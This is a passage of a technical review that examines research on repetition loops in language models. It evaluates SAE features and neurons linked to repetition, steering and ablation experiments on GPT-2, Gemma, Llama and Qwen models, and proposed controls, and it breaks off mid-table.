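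The two highest-ranking layers were 9 and 11 in GPT-2 small, 22 and 24 in Gemma-2-2B, and 24 and 29 in Llama-3.1-8B. All six are in the last third of their model. Yao and colleagues conclude that repetition features are mainly in the intermediate and final layers, but these were the only layers they searched systematically. One of their examples of a feature that causes repetition comes from layer 7.

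They then steered each feature in these layers separately while the model answered randomly chosen questions. A feature counted as a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4, and as a "common" feature otherwise. There were three sets of questions: enumeration questions, which ask for lists such as types of cheese or countries with monarchies; academic questions; and everyday factual questions.

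The threshold of 0.4 comes from human judgments of 100 pairs of texts. Yao and colleagues don't report how many judges there were or how often the judges agreed, and they acknowledge that another threshold would give a different set of features. In the four pairs they print, the judges marked a steered text with a score of 0.54 as repetitive, and texts with scores of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.07 as not repetitive. The text that scored 0.35 contains "dear god please help me! I am so confused about this!" twice in a row. A reader could reasonably have called that text repetitive, although Hiraoka and Inui require three copies for a loop.

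### Switching the features on and off

The table shows the average repeat score with no intervention, with all of a layer's repetition features activated, and with all of them deactivated.

| Model and layer | Enumeration questions | Academic questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 0.37 / 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.58 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.55 / 0.17 |
| GPT-2 small, 11 | 0.35 / 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.51 / 0.18 |
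| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 / 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.48 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.29 / 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.28 / 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.46 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.43 / 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 / 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.45 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.39 / 0.14 |

Activating the repetition features raised the score by 0.24 to 0.41 in every case, while activating the same number of common features never raised it by more than 0.05.

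Yao and colleagues also activated only the most influential 10 percent of the features, which is about one feature, since each of their lists has 10 to 14 entries. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, this raised the score on enumeration questions from 0.37 to 0.55, half the increase from activating all the listed features. Deactivating the top 10 percent lowered the score only from 0.37 to 0.33. So a single feature can cause a lot of repetition when activated, even if it accounts for little of the repetition that arises naturally.

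The scores with no intervention give a rough idea of the noise. The choice of layer doesn't affect an unsteered model, so each model's two rows should have the same scores without intervention. They differ by up to 0.04, perhaps because the runs used different questions. Deactivation never lowered the score by more than 0.03 on academic and everyday questions, so those changes could all be noise. The change in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B on enumeration questions could be noise too.

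The drops of 0.18 and 0.13 in GPT-2 small on enumeration questions are much more convincing than the drops of 0.07 to 0.09 in the other models. The smaller drops are harder to judge because deactivating only the top 10 percent of the features in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B raised the score by a similar amount, from 0.29 to 0.36.

Yao and colleagues attribute the small changes on academic and everyday questions to a lack of repetition to remove. This is plausible, because a score around 0.2 may reflect only the normal reuse of words like "the" and "is". However, in a separate comparison with sampling methods, they report that deactivation lowered GPT-2 small's score on academic questions from 0.25 to 0.14, and they don't explain why the two results differ.

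### What deactivation did to the answers

In one printed example, GPT-2 small was asked for as many famous English songs as possible and got stuck on "The Godfather". With all the repetition features in layer 9 deactivated, it gave three different answers without getting stuck. One of them credits "Gone With the Wind" to Eminem, but the model had made the same kind of error before the intervention, when it credited "The Godfather" to Michael Jackson. Several of the deactivated features concern names, yet the model still wrote plenty of names, so at least in this example, deactivation stopped the repetition without removing the subject.

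In a second, less encouraging example, Llama-3.1-8B had to write as many names beginning with A as it could, and it cycled through Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony and Andrew. After Yao and colleagues deactivated ten features related to names, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.13. But the new answer adds only Anna to the three names given in the question, followed by a question to the user, "Can you think of any more?" The loop stopped because the model stopped listing names, as in Hiraoka and Inui's driveway example. Yao and colleagues judge that answer quality was unaffected in this and two other examples, but this answer barely attempts the task. The two runs may also have used different prompts, since the original answer is printed without the three example names.

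Neither of the other two answers in this group had looped before deactivation. Deactivation lowered the score for the Golden Gate Bridge answer from 8/42 to 7/42, a difference of one word, and the score for an answer about a calculus theorem from 2/42 to 1/35.

Yao and colleagues also deactivated six features related to Rome and the Vatican, three of which they call repetition features. Llama-3.1-8B still correctly placed the Vatican on the west bank of the Tiber, which they take as evidence that deactivation preserves knowledge. It could also mean that deactivating a few features in one layer is too weak to remove knowledge of a subject, because the model has the same information elsewhere.

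The repeat score in this example fell from 0.225 to 0.161, but the original text includes the question and the new text doesn't. Without the question, the original answer has 33 words, five of which had occurred before, for a score of 0.152, which is slightly lower than the new text's score.

### Selecting features by the effect they are supposed to explain

Yao and colleagues selected features that raised the repeat score when activated, then activated them again and found that the score rose. They don't say whether the second test used different questions. If it used the same ones, some features might look effective only because they happened to raise the score on those questions.

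Chance probably inflated the scores used to select the repetition features. Each feature had to score at least 0.4 on its own to qualify, but in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, activating all the repetition features together on everyday questions gave a score of only 0.39. Activating the most influential 10 percent gave 0.36. This later test therefore can't have been an exact repeat of the selection test. But 0.39 is still far above the 0.15 that the model scored without steering, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

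The feature lists in the appendix contain 164 different features across the six layers. Of these, 30 qualified with at least two sets of questions, including 11 that qualified with all three. Almost no features would recur if the lists were random, because each list holds about a dozen entries from a dictionary of 16,000 or more, so the recurring features reliably raise the score. The other 134 qualified with only one set of questions. A general repetition feature should work whatever the question is about, so many of these may depend on the topic or may have barely passed the threshold by chance.

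The lists appear to be incomplete, although they are supposed to contain all the repetition features found. The case studies with Llama-3.1-8B describe 13 features in layer 24 as repetition features, but none of them is in the lists for that layer. Every list also has between 10 and 14 entries, which is strange because the models, dictionaries and baseline scores differ. On enumeration questions, GPT-2 small already scored 0.37 in layer 9 without steering, so a feature had to add only 0.03 to qualify. One would expect more than 11 features to do that.

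The control experiment used a random sample of common features that excluded every feature that had passed the threshold. The effect of this exclusion depends on the length of the full list. If the printed lists were complete, the effect would be small, because layer 9 of GPT-2 small would have only 31 repetition features among more than 23,000, and a random sample of 11 would include one of them about once in 70 draws. If hundreds of features can pass the threshold, a random sample drawn without the exclusion would more often include some that cause repetition.

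A bigger problem is that many control features may have hardly affected the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied two Gemma-2 models, using SAEs from the same family as those Yao and colleagues used. They gave each feature an output score, which measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the tokens its direction points to. About 60 percent of the features scored below 0.01. If the control features do nothing, comparing them with a repetition feature that strongly changes the output shows only that the repetition feature has an effect.

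A better control would match the repetition features in how much they change the output, like the second set of random directions in *How Far Can You Steer?* *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of which features are easy to steer with, uses a measure that would allow this:

δ(f) = Σ |p_steered(t) − p_base(t)|,

which adds up how much steering with feature f changes the probability of each possible next token t, averaged over a separate set of prompts. One could then match each repetition feature with a control that has a similar δ.

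*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behavior are often not the best ones for steering it. Selecting features by their effect avoids this problem, but it doesn't test whether the features are involved in natural loops.

### Is a feature for names a repetition feature?

None of the 164 features has a description that mentions repetition or copying. Of the 11 that qualified with all three sets of questions, five concern names, three concern dates or periods of time, and three concern numbers or mathematics. Yao and colleagues conclude that names are the most likely to cause repetition, but they don't report how common features about names are in these layers. If a third of all the features in a layer concerned names, finding many of them among the repetition features would be unremarkable.

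The descriptions, which language models write, are also a poor guide to what a feature does. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features, describes a feature in layer 1 of GPT-2 small as "words related to repetition". A second model described the same feature as "instances of the word 'repeat'". A feature like this could respond to a sentence about repetition but not to an actual loop. The descriptions can be wrong, too. The lists describe feature 14512 in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B once as concerning rugby players and once as concerning modal verbs.

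An accurate description of when a feature is active may not describe its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues found that features closely tied to their input tokens were mostly in early layers, while features that promote particular output tokens were mostly in the last third of layers. Few features did both. The six layers that Yao and colleagues searched are all in the last third, so we should expect many features there to promote particular tokens.

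A feature for a topic can cause repetition even if it has nothing to do with loops. Steering adds the same direction at every step, so it keeps favoring the same words. If it raises the logit of "period" by 3 each time, the odds of that word are multiplied by about 20, which turns a probability of 10 percent into 69 percent. Once the word has appeared several times, the model's ordinary tendency to copy from its context can then sustain the loop.

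In one printed example, Yao and colleagues amplified feature 14137 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which concerns periods of time and qualified with all three sets of questions. The model then answered a question about physical quantities with "period period period period period", followed by variants of the word and by "span", "time" and "duration". The text was about little except periods of time. The judges marked it as repetitive, but it has no fixed cycle and wouldn't count as a loop under Hiraoka and Inui's rule. When Arad and colleagues steered too strongly with a feature for hair, the model similarly wrote "hair" over and over.

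Another example is harder to explain in this way. Feature 20199, in layer 7, responds to names of places or people mentioned when someone is speaking. The question was whether an object can have a negative distance traveled. With the feature amplified, the model copied the whole question again and again in two of three answers. In the third, it copied the question once and then wrote something else. The question contains no names, so the feature can't have caused the loop just by promoting names. It may have strengthened copying directly, or it may have disturbed the model enough for copying to take over. The second explanation is plausible because these models readily echo questions even without steering. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continued "Do you know where the Golden Gate Bridge is located?" with "Do you know what the Golden Gate Bridge looks like?"

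For comparison, Yao and colleagues amplified a feature for political campaigns. The model began to mention presidents in unrelated answers, but the score rose by only 0.10, to 0.16. So amplifying a topic feature doesn't always cause a loop. However, this is only one example, and the two features may have differed in how strongly they changed the output.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would amplify each feature in texts on many subjects and record what the model repeats. A topic feature should make it repeat words from that topic, while a repetition feature should make it repeat whatever is already in the text. The second would deactivate the feature in natural loops on unrelated subjects. If a feature for names helps sustain loops about drains or seasonings, its description is too narrow. If it only affects loops made of names, it is probably helping the model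 write names, and the loop stops because the model can no longer write them.

Yao and colleagues also don't report how active their features are when a model loops without steering. Measuring this would take little compute, since it only requires running the encoder on looping texts. *Qwen-Scope* started with this measurement, choosing features whose activation rose during spontaneous loops and then testing them by steering.

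## Do loops and legitimate repetition use the same features?

The Qwen team found that the features that activate in loops also activate when the model copies out a question on request. They had expected loops and benign repetition to activate different features, because a loop is a breakdown of normal behavior. The overlap changed how they trained their models not to loop.

### Features that rise between the first copy and the last

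The team analyzed the features of Qwen3-8B using a separate SAE for each of its 36 layers. They had trained these SAEs on text from the model's pretraining data, totaling 0.5 billion tokens according to Alibaba Cloud's announcement of the release.

They collected responses in which the model had fallen into endless repetition without any intervention. For each repeated token, they compared the activation of every feature at two points:

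rise of feature i = fᵢ(last occurrence of the token) − fᵢ(first occurrence).

Suppose a response repeats "check the units" forty times. If a feature's activation is 0.2 at the first "units" and 11.2 at the last, its rise is 11. The team called the features with the largest rises "repetition features."

Comparing two occurrences of the same token fixes a weakness in Hiraoka and Inui's score, which could pick out a neuron that only responds to a word in the loop. A feature for the word "units" would be about as active at the first occurrence as at the last, so its rise would be near zero. But the last occurrence comes much later in the text, and the model usually gives it a much higher probability, so a feature that tracks position or predictability would also rise. The team's plot of a normal response is evidence against position, because the repetition feature stays near zero from beginning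 to end. It doesn't rule out predictability, since ordinary text is rarely predictable for long.

The team had also expected the activation to grow as the loop continued, but it jumped at the onset and then stayed high. In Hiraoka and Inui's study, by contrast, the top neurons kept rising over the first 30 tokens. We would expect a sudden rise from a feature that detects repetition, while a gradual rise would better match copying that grows stronger with each copy. The plot covers only one repetition feature in one looping response, so other features may behave differently.

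### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the features affect the output, the team steered the model with them. Adding a feature's direction d made normal responses start repeating, and subtracting it made loop-prone responses repeat less than without steering. The team tested several layers and plotted the results as curves but didn't state the repetition rates or sample sizes in the text.

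These tests are stronger evidence than the rise in activation alone, but they lack a control that the team used in the same report to study models that slip into Chinese mid-answer. There, the team subtracted the direction of an irrelevant language and found almost no effect. They describe no similar test of an unrelated feature for repetition, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general rather than from the specific feature.

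If a feature has an activation of 12 in a loop, subtracting a fixed 12d removes it. Where the feature was inactive, the same subtraction pushes the residual stream 12 units in the opposite direction, which may rarely happen in normal operation. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the activation to nearly zero.

### The same features when the model copies a question

The evidence that loops and legitimate repetition share features consists of two examples from Qwen3-8B. In one, a user tells the model to repeat the whole request before answering, and the model copies it word for word. In the other, the model answers a multiple-choice question by copying each option before commenting on it. The features from the endless loops are highly active in both responses, with activations above 5 on many of the copied tokens.

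The multiple-choice example is the more informative of the two because the user didn't ask the model to copy the options, and the model copies each one only once, with new text in between. So the features can become active without many cycles or an instruction to repeat, and they seem to respond to copying in general.

However, the way the team found the features made this result likely. They compared later copies with first occurrences, so any feature that responds to text the model has already seen could score high. To find features specific to loops, they would have had to compare a late copy in a loop with a copy a user had asked for. Their examples show that loops and legitimate repetition share some features, but loops could also have features of their own.

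The SAE might also be unable to represent such features, because pretraining data contains plenty of quotations, refrains and tables but probably few endless loops. Even if the model had a distinct internal state for loops, the SAE might represent it with the features it learned for ordinary copying. Training an SAE on a mixture of normal and looping outputs would test this. An easier check would be to compare the SAEs that the team released for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have either 32,000 or 128,000 features per layer. The larger SAEs can make finer distinctions, so they might have separate features for loops and ordinary copying where the smaller ones have a shared feature.

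Two examples are also too few to show how far the overlap extends. The team doesn't say how many features they compared, or whether the average activation is as high in benign repetition as in loops. Neither example contains a refrain, a table or a sentence that the user wants written twenty times, all of which would resemble a loop much more closely than a single copy does.

### Why the team did not train the features away

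The team already had a method for suppressing unwanted features during training, which they had used against unexpected switches of language. It adds a penalty to the normal training loss:

L = L_cross-entropy + λ L_reduce,

L_reduce = average of Σ ReLU(f_s(x) − a_s).

Here f_s(x) is the value of language feature s before the SAE sets the weaker features to zero, and a_s is its normal average in the language of the text. The penalty applies only when the feature rises above that average, and λ sets its weight. With the larger of two training sets, the penalty cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that slipped into Chinese from 0.81 to 0.22 percent. The reduction in Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 0.96 to 0.66 percent.

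The method works for Chinese because the penalty can skip training texts in Chinese, where the feature should be active. Marking every place where a model should repeat something is much harder. Fine-tuning data consists mostly of good answers, so nearly all the repetition in it is legitimate, and a penalty on repetition features would mostly discourage the model from repeating things when it should.

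The team rejected the method because it risked damaging normal repetition. This is a sensible prediction, but they didn't test it. They could have suppressed the features while the model was copying a user's request and counted the errors. If the copy had stayed accurate, the features would have been active in benign repetition without being needed for it. (The follow-up to Hiraoka and Inui's study did measure a related cost, the effect of ablation on in-context learning.)

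### Training on loops made on purpose

The team used these features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, rather than suppressing the features. In this training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. This works poorly against loops because they are rare. If one answer in 1,000 loops and the model writes eight answers per prompt, fewer than one prompt in 100 will produce a loop.

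The team first tried using steering to produce better answers, but steering couldn't make the model reason correctly through several steps, and it risked teaching the model unnatural language. Bad answers are easier to produce, and it doesn't matter if they are clumsy, because the model learns to avoid them. The final method has five steps:

1. For each prompt, generate G − 1 answers normally.
2. Generate one more answer while adding the direction of the repetition features at every token.
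3. Score all G answers.
4. Compare each score with the others in the group.
5. Update the model to favor the answers that did better than the rest.

The comparison in step 4 comes from DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. It subtracts the group's mean from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three normal answers score 1 and the steered answer loops and scores 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each normal answer gets +0.58 and the looping answer gets −1.73. Without the loop, all the scores would be equal, so the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

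The steering applies only while the model generates the bad answer. The update then makes the unsteered model less likely to write another copy when its context already contains several. It doesn't penalize the repetition features, so after training they could remain just as active in repeated text while the model responds to that text differently. The team doesn't report whether this happened.

They compared the method with ordinary DAPO on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, measuring loops on about 10,000 prompts held out of training. With the method, the share of looping responses dropped sharply early in training and ended very low in all three models. Ordinary DAPO reduced it only modestly. They again report these rates only as curves, but they list benchmark scores. The table shows two of the six benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and IFEval (following instructions).

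| Model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary RL | RL with steered loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.80 | 46.48 | 52.36 |
| | IFEval | 42.29 | 40.10 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.12 | 70.96 | 72.40 |
| | IFEval | 71.04 | 70.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |
| | IFEval | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |

Math scores improved in every model, perhaps because fewer solutions ended in loops. IFEval scores fell slightly in all three. The standard version of IFEval includes prompts that tell the model to repeat the request before answering, much like the "farmer" example, but the team doesn't break the scores down by type of instruction, and differences of one or two points could be noise. So we don't know whether the method preserved benign repetition, which was the reason for choosing it.

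The comparison also doesn't show that the SAE features were necessary. The team could have made looping answers without them, for example by pasting repeated text into normal answers. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B without internal features, using preferences between tokens at the points where loops begin. The best version produced no detected loops on 400 new prompts, compared with 74 or 181 before training, depending on the detector.

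### Does the feature drive the loop, or does the model fail to stop?

If loops and benign repetition share features, something else must explain why only benign repetition ends. The features may represent that text is repeating, with loops occurring because whatever should end the repetition fails. A model that copies a question eventually reaches the end of the question, but in a loop each earlier copy leads into another, so copying alone never reaches an end. Alternatively, the features may drive copying, with a loop occurring when they become too strong.

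The steering results fit both explanations. If later layers normally continue a pattern when the features indicate repetition, forcing the features on will produce copying and suppressing them will reduce it. This would be true even if the features behaved normally in loops and the fault was elsewhere.

Some models seem to fail specifically at stopping. *ROSS* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-4B that often solved a mathematics problem correctly and then kept repeating the answer. It wrote the final answer at least five times in 84.5 percent of responses and averaged 628 final answers per response. Retraining on selected parts of the model's own correct solutions lowered the 84.5 percent figure to 21.5 percent. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model labeled a response as final, then kept returning to the same ending.

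An intervention can remove repetition without restoring a normal ending. When Lazaridis and colleagues edited 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, detected repetition disappeared from 111 of 181 looping responses, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the token limit. With the preference training, all 181 were free of detected repetition, but 113 still hit the limit. Some of these responses may have needed more tokens, and others may have kept paraphrasing the same point without triggering the detector.

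A model can also carry information about a loop without using it to stop. In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), simple classifiers distinguished looping from normal internal states with at least 99 percent accuracy, and *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) reports that the two can be distinguished at the ends of paragraphs. However, a classifier can succeed by using anything that differs in a loop, including the narrower vocabulary. In a more direct example from Lazaridis and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B wrote "I am looping" while trying to recall an episode title and then carried on.

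*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a similar gap in a different task. Asked to count ten copies of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, although a linear readout could recover the correct count from the model's residual stream in nearly every layer. A late feed-forward network introduced the wrong answer, and removing that network's output changed the answer. The test prompts differed only in the number of words, so the readout may have measured prompt length instead of the count. The study supports the general idea that a model can represent something it fails to use, but it isn't evidence about loops.

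### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test would compare natural loops with requested repetition of the same text. Researchers could take the repeated sentence from a loop and ask the model to write it exactly ten times, then answer a question. They would keep only the runs in which the model stops after the tenth copy, and compare the activity of the repetition features at the same point in both cases, for example at the fifth copy in each. If the features were equally active, excessive activation couldn't explain the loop.

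If the features were more active in the loop, the next step would be to raise them to that level during the requested repetition. If the model then wrote an eleventh copy, that would support the view that strong activation of these features drives the loop. If it still stopped after ten, something else would have to explain the loop.

The researchers could also record the model's internal state just before it correctly stops repeating, then copy the relevant part of that state into a loop while holding the repetition features at their looping level. If the loop ended cleanly, this would suggest that it had lacked a signal to stop.

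Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, ran a similar experiment on networks much smaller than a language model. The networks had to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce an end token. In one type of network, which was recurrent and had 128 units, Dräger edited the internal state between copies to resemble a state with one fewer copy remaining. The network then stopped one copy early, and its whole output was correct for 94.4 percent of new sequences.

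In linear state space models, Dräger disrupted the signal that carried the requested number of copies. The models still copied at least 99.9 percent of the symbols correctly but stopped at the right step in fewer than 5 percent of runs. So copying can survive when stopping fails, at least in these networks, which had learned to count down to an explicit target. A language model has no such target in most natural loops, so researchers would have to find out what normally makes it stop before they could transfer that signal. Dräger's edit to the recurrent network also acted on the whole internal state. In a language model, an edit that broad could change the repetition features too, so the proposed experiment would have to hold them fixed.

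## If steering a feature produces a loop, what does that prove?

The ten-copy experiment would test whether increasing the activation of repetition features makes a model write an eleventh copy when asked for ten. An eleventh copy would be good evidence that these features drive repetition only if increasing unrelated features by a similar amount didn't also produce one. Strong steering can make a model repeat itself whatever the feature represents, much as activating random neurons produced many loops in Hiraoka and Inui's study.

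### Repetition as a side effect of steering

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower by steering with a single SAE feature. The feature's highest recorded activation on ordinary text was 4.77. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered as if it were a large metal structure at strength 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at strength 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at strength 8, but the model mentioned the tower at 11. Above strength 20, it almost always wrote gibberish.

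The best overall steering strength was about twice the feature's highest natural activation. Even at that strength, 27 percent of the 3-grams in the answers were repeats. At higher strengths, the model stopped mentioning the Eiffel Tower and wrote "E E E E E", probably the beginning of "Eiffel".

Steering for emotion or toxicity gives similar results. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) combined ten SAE features into one direction and steered two models away from toxicity, or toward fear or sadness. Past a certain strength, perplexity and the share of repeated 3-grams and 4-grams rose sharply, so they chose strengths just below that point: 30 to 35 for Gemma-2 2B and 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1-8B. They report the repetition rates at these strengths only as curves.

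Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2 models with a feature linked to step-by-step reasoning. Constant steering led to outputs such as "Since Since Since". Xie reduced this repetition by starting at a strength of 400 or 600, depending on the model, and lowering it to about 1 within nine tokens, so the model wrote most of the answer with almost no steering.

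These features were relevant to what the researchers wanted the model to write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, instead steered with features chosen at random from those unrelated to the question, such as a feature for culinary terms for a question about organizing closets. At high steering strengths, the answers still degraded into repetition, even with a decoding penalty against it.

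Steering along a direction can reduce repetition at moderate strengths but bring it back when the steering is too strong. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this for an estimated repetition direction in models that refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token.

### Why strong steering causes repetition

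Steering may cause a loop by pushing activations outside the range seen in training, so that later layers no longer process them properly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as a hypothesis for why steering degrades performance, and notes that the risk grows with steering strength. The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model repeats itself instead of writing random words.

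Eshraghi and colleagues tested three safeguards together on Gemma-2 2B: restoring the steered vector to its original length, limiting how far it can move along the steering direction, and applying a decoding penalty. Perplexity fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition fell to about a third. This only weakly supports the out-of-range explanation, because the decoding penalty would reduce repetition whatever its cause. They also kept the safeguards on in their main experiments, where repetition still rose sharply at high steering strengths. Excessive vector length therefore can't be the whole cause, although the vector's direction could still be unusual.

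A second explanation is that steering suppresses the likely continuations, leaving copying as the most probable option. Suppose two sensible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a token copied from earlier text has 0.1. If steering lowers the logits of the two sensible tokens by 3 and leaves the third unchanged, the copied token's probability rises to 0.69, even though steering did not strengthen copying. Eshraghi and colleagues credit this idea to Louapre, whose article reports the repetition but doesn't explain it this way. Neither source tested it. One test would be to switch off the induction heads during strong steering. If the explanation is right, the output should become disordered instead of repetitive.

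The best-supported explanation for one-word loops is that the steering direction itself promotes the repeated word. Yao and colleagues' feature for periods of time probably did this. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built a direction that makes models explain things by analogy. Gemma-2-9B-IT gave useful analogies at strength 1, but at strength 2 it wrote "imagine" 37 to 40 times per answer, compared with 0 to 2 times without steering.

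Xu then removed the parts of the direction that directly raise the logits of "imagine" and a few related words. This shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 percent, but "imagine" now appeared 3 to 6 times. The loop therefore depended much more on which words the vector promoted than on how far it moved the activations. At strengths of 3 and above, the edited vector could still make the model repeat other words, such as "okay" or "picture". Random vectors of the same length left the quality scores unchanged at strengths up to 2, though Xu didn't report repetition counts for them.

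At extreme strengths, any direction can have this effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

logits = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ.

Here h is the original residual stream at the steered layer, v is the steering direction, α is its strength, and R(α) is everything else the other layers contribute. LN rescales the vector to a standard size, and W is the final matrix. R(α) stays bounded as α grows, so αv eventually dominates the sum. For example, ignoring R(α), if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), but a strength of 200 gives (203, 4), which points almost exactly along v. After rescaling, the vector retains almost nothing of the original text.

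In tests on eleven models, a few tokens dominated at high steering strengths. Steering toward joy, for example, put "happiness" and "laughter" among the leading candidates. The researchers didn't measure repetition or steer with SAE features, but the formula implies that if the logits no longer depend on the text, greedy decoding picks the same token at every step, even when the steering direction is random.

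Nearly constant logits would produce only loops that are one token long, such as "E E E E E". To repeat a whole sentence, the model has to choose a different token after each word, so it must still be using its context. Sentence-length loops, such as the alternating sentences about kitchen sinks in Hiraoka and Inui's experiment, are therefore better evidence of copying, although the out-of-range and suppression explanations could still apply to them.

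### What a convincing steering test needs

Researchers should choose the features on one set of prompts and test them on another. The ablation experiment by McKenzie and colleagues is a good example, although it concerns self-correction rather than loops. They found 26 features associated with Llama-3.3-70B correcting itself after steering pushed it off topic. Zeroing these features reduced the share of answers with an explicit restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent in nearly 4,900 runs, while zeroing random features caused no reduction. On new prompts, zeroing the chosen features reduced successful self-corrections by 30 to 45 percent.

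The controls also need to match the size of the intervention. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same fixed strength can be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another, because the residual stream varies in length. It therefore defines strength as a fraction of the current length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂,

where v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation in any layer or model.

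Besides random directions, the diffusion study tests directions estimated from shuffled data. It shuffles the labels that mark which texts are repetitive, then estimates a direction the same way as before. If these directions changed repetition as much as the real one, the effect couldn't come from the contrast between repetitive and normal text. At suitable strengths, neither the random nor the shuffled directions reliably reproduced the reduction in repetition. Tests with SAE features also need the matched control features that Yao and colleagues' study lacked.

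Steering should produce loops at activation levels that occur naturally. If a feature ranges from 0 to 12 in spontaneous loops, researchers could set it to 3, 6, 9 and 12 in normal text. More loops at each step would be much stronger evidence that the feature drives natural looping than a sudden collapse at 50. If nothing happened at 12, the feature could still matter in natural loops, where other features are active with it. Researchers could test this by setting all the repetition features to their looping levels together.

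The order of the effects is also informative. When *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many personality traits at strengths from 1 to 20, the intended trait usually became more visible at first and then faded, while coherence fell steadily. With the Eiffel Tower feature, mentions of the tower similarly rose before repetition took over. If a feature's main effect is repetition, we would instead expect loops to begin while the text is still fluent and on topic.

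None of the steering experiments described so far meets all these conditions, so none shows that repetition neurons or SAE features cause loops at their normal activation levels.

### Why ablation can understate or overstate a component's role

When researchers remove a component, later components can compensate by changing their output, which is called self-repair. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer adds 3 to the logit of the repeated token. When the neuron is set to zero, a later attention head adds 2 more than before, so the logit falls by only 1. Counting loops before and after zeroing the neuron would then make it look much less important than it normally is.

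The rescaling before the final matrix can have a similar effect even if no other component responds. In a residual stream of (6, 8), for example, the first number might measure the push toward the repeated token. The vector's length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the first number 0.6. Removing a component that contributed (2, 3) leaves (4, 5), which has a length of about 6.4, so the first number is 0.62 after rescaling. The push toward the repeated token rose slightly, even though the removed component had supplied a third of it before rescaling.

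Researchers can measure self-repair by running the ablation twice, once letting the later components respond normally and once holding them at their values from before the ablation. The difference between the two effects shows how much the later components compensated.

Self-repair can't explain every weak ablation result. The last layer had more of Hiraoka and Inui's repetition neurons than any other layer, and only the rescaling and the final matrix come after that layer's neurons, so no later component can compensate for their loss within the same step. The loop may instead continue because of redundancy, meaning that other components were already promoting the repeated token before the ablation.

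A model can also compensate for steering through the text it writes. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward a feature for body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still active. Such recoveries occurred in 3.8 percent of steered answers, while the model made no explicit restarts without steering. If a model can recover from a steered loop this way, counting only answers that still loop at the end would understate the effect of steering.

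Zeroing can also overstate a component's role by giving it an unnatural value. If a neuron's average activation rises from 5.0 before a loop to 5.5 during it, setting it to zero removes 5.5, eleven times the change associated with the loop, and may disrupt the text for unrelated reasons. Setting it to 5.0 would remove only the increase. This is less of a concern for SAE features, which are zero at most tokens. But if a feature is always active in repeated text, zeroing it there creates an unusual combination of activations that later layers might not process well.

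### Do the same features appear in every SAE?

A repetition feature comes from one SAE's dictionary, and another SAE trained on the same model might divide the activations differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

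The results depend on the type of SAE. The table compares three types with similar numbers of active features per token. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 being perfect.

| SAE type | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% of other runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
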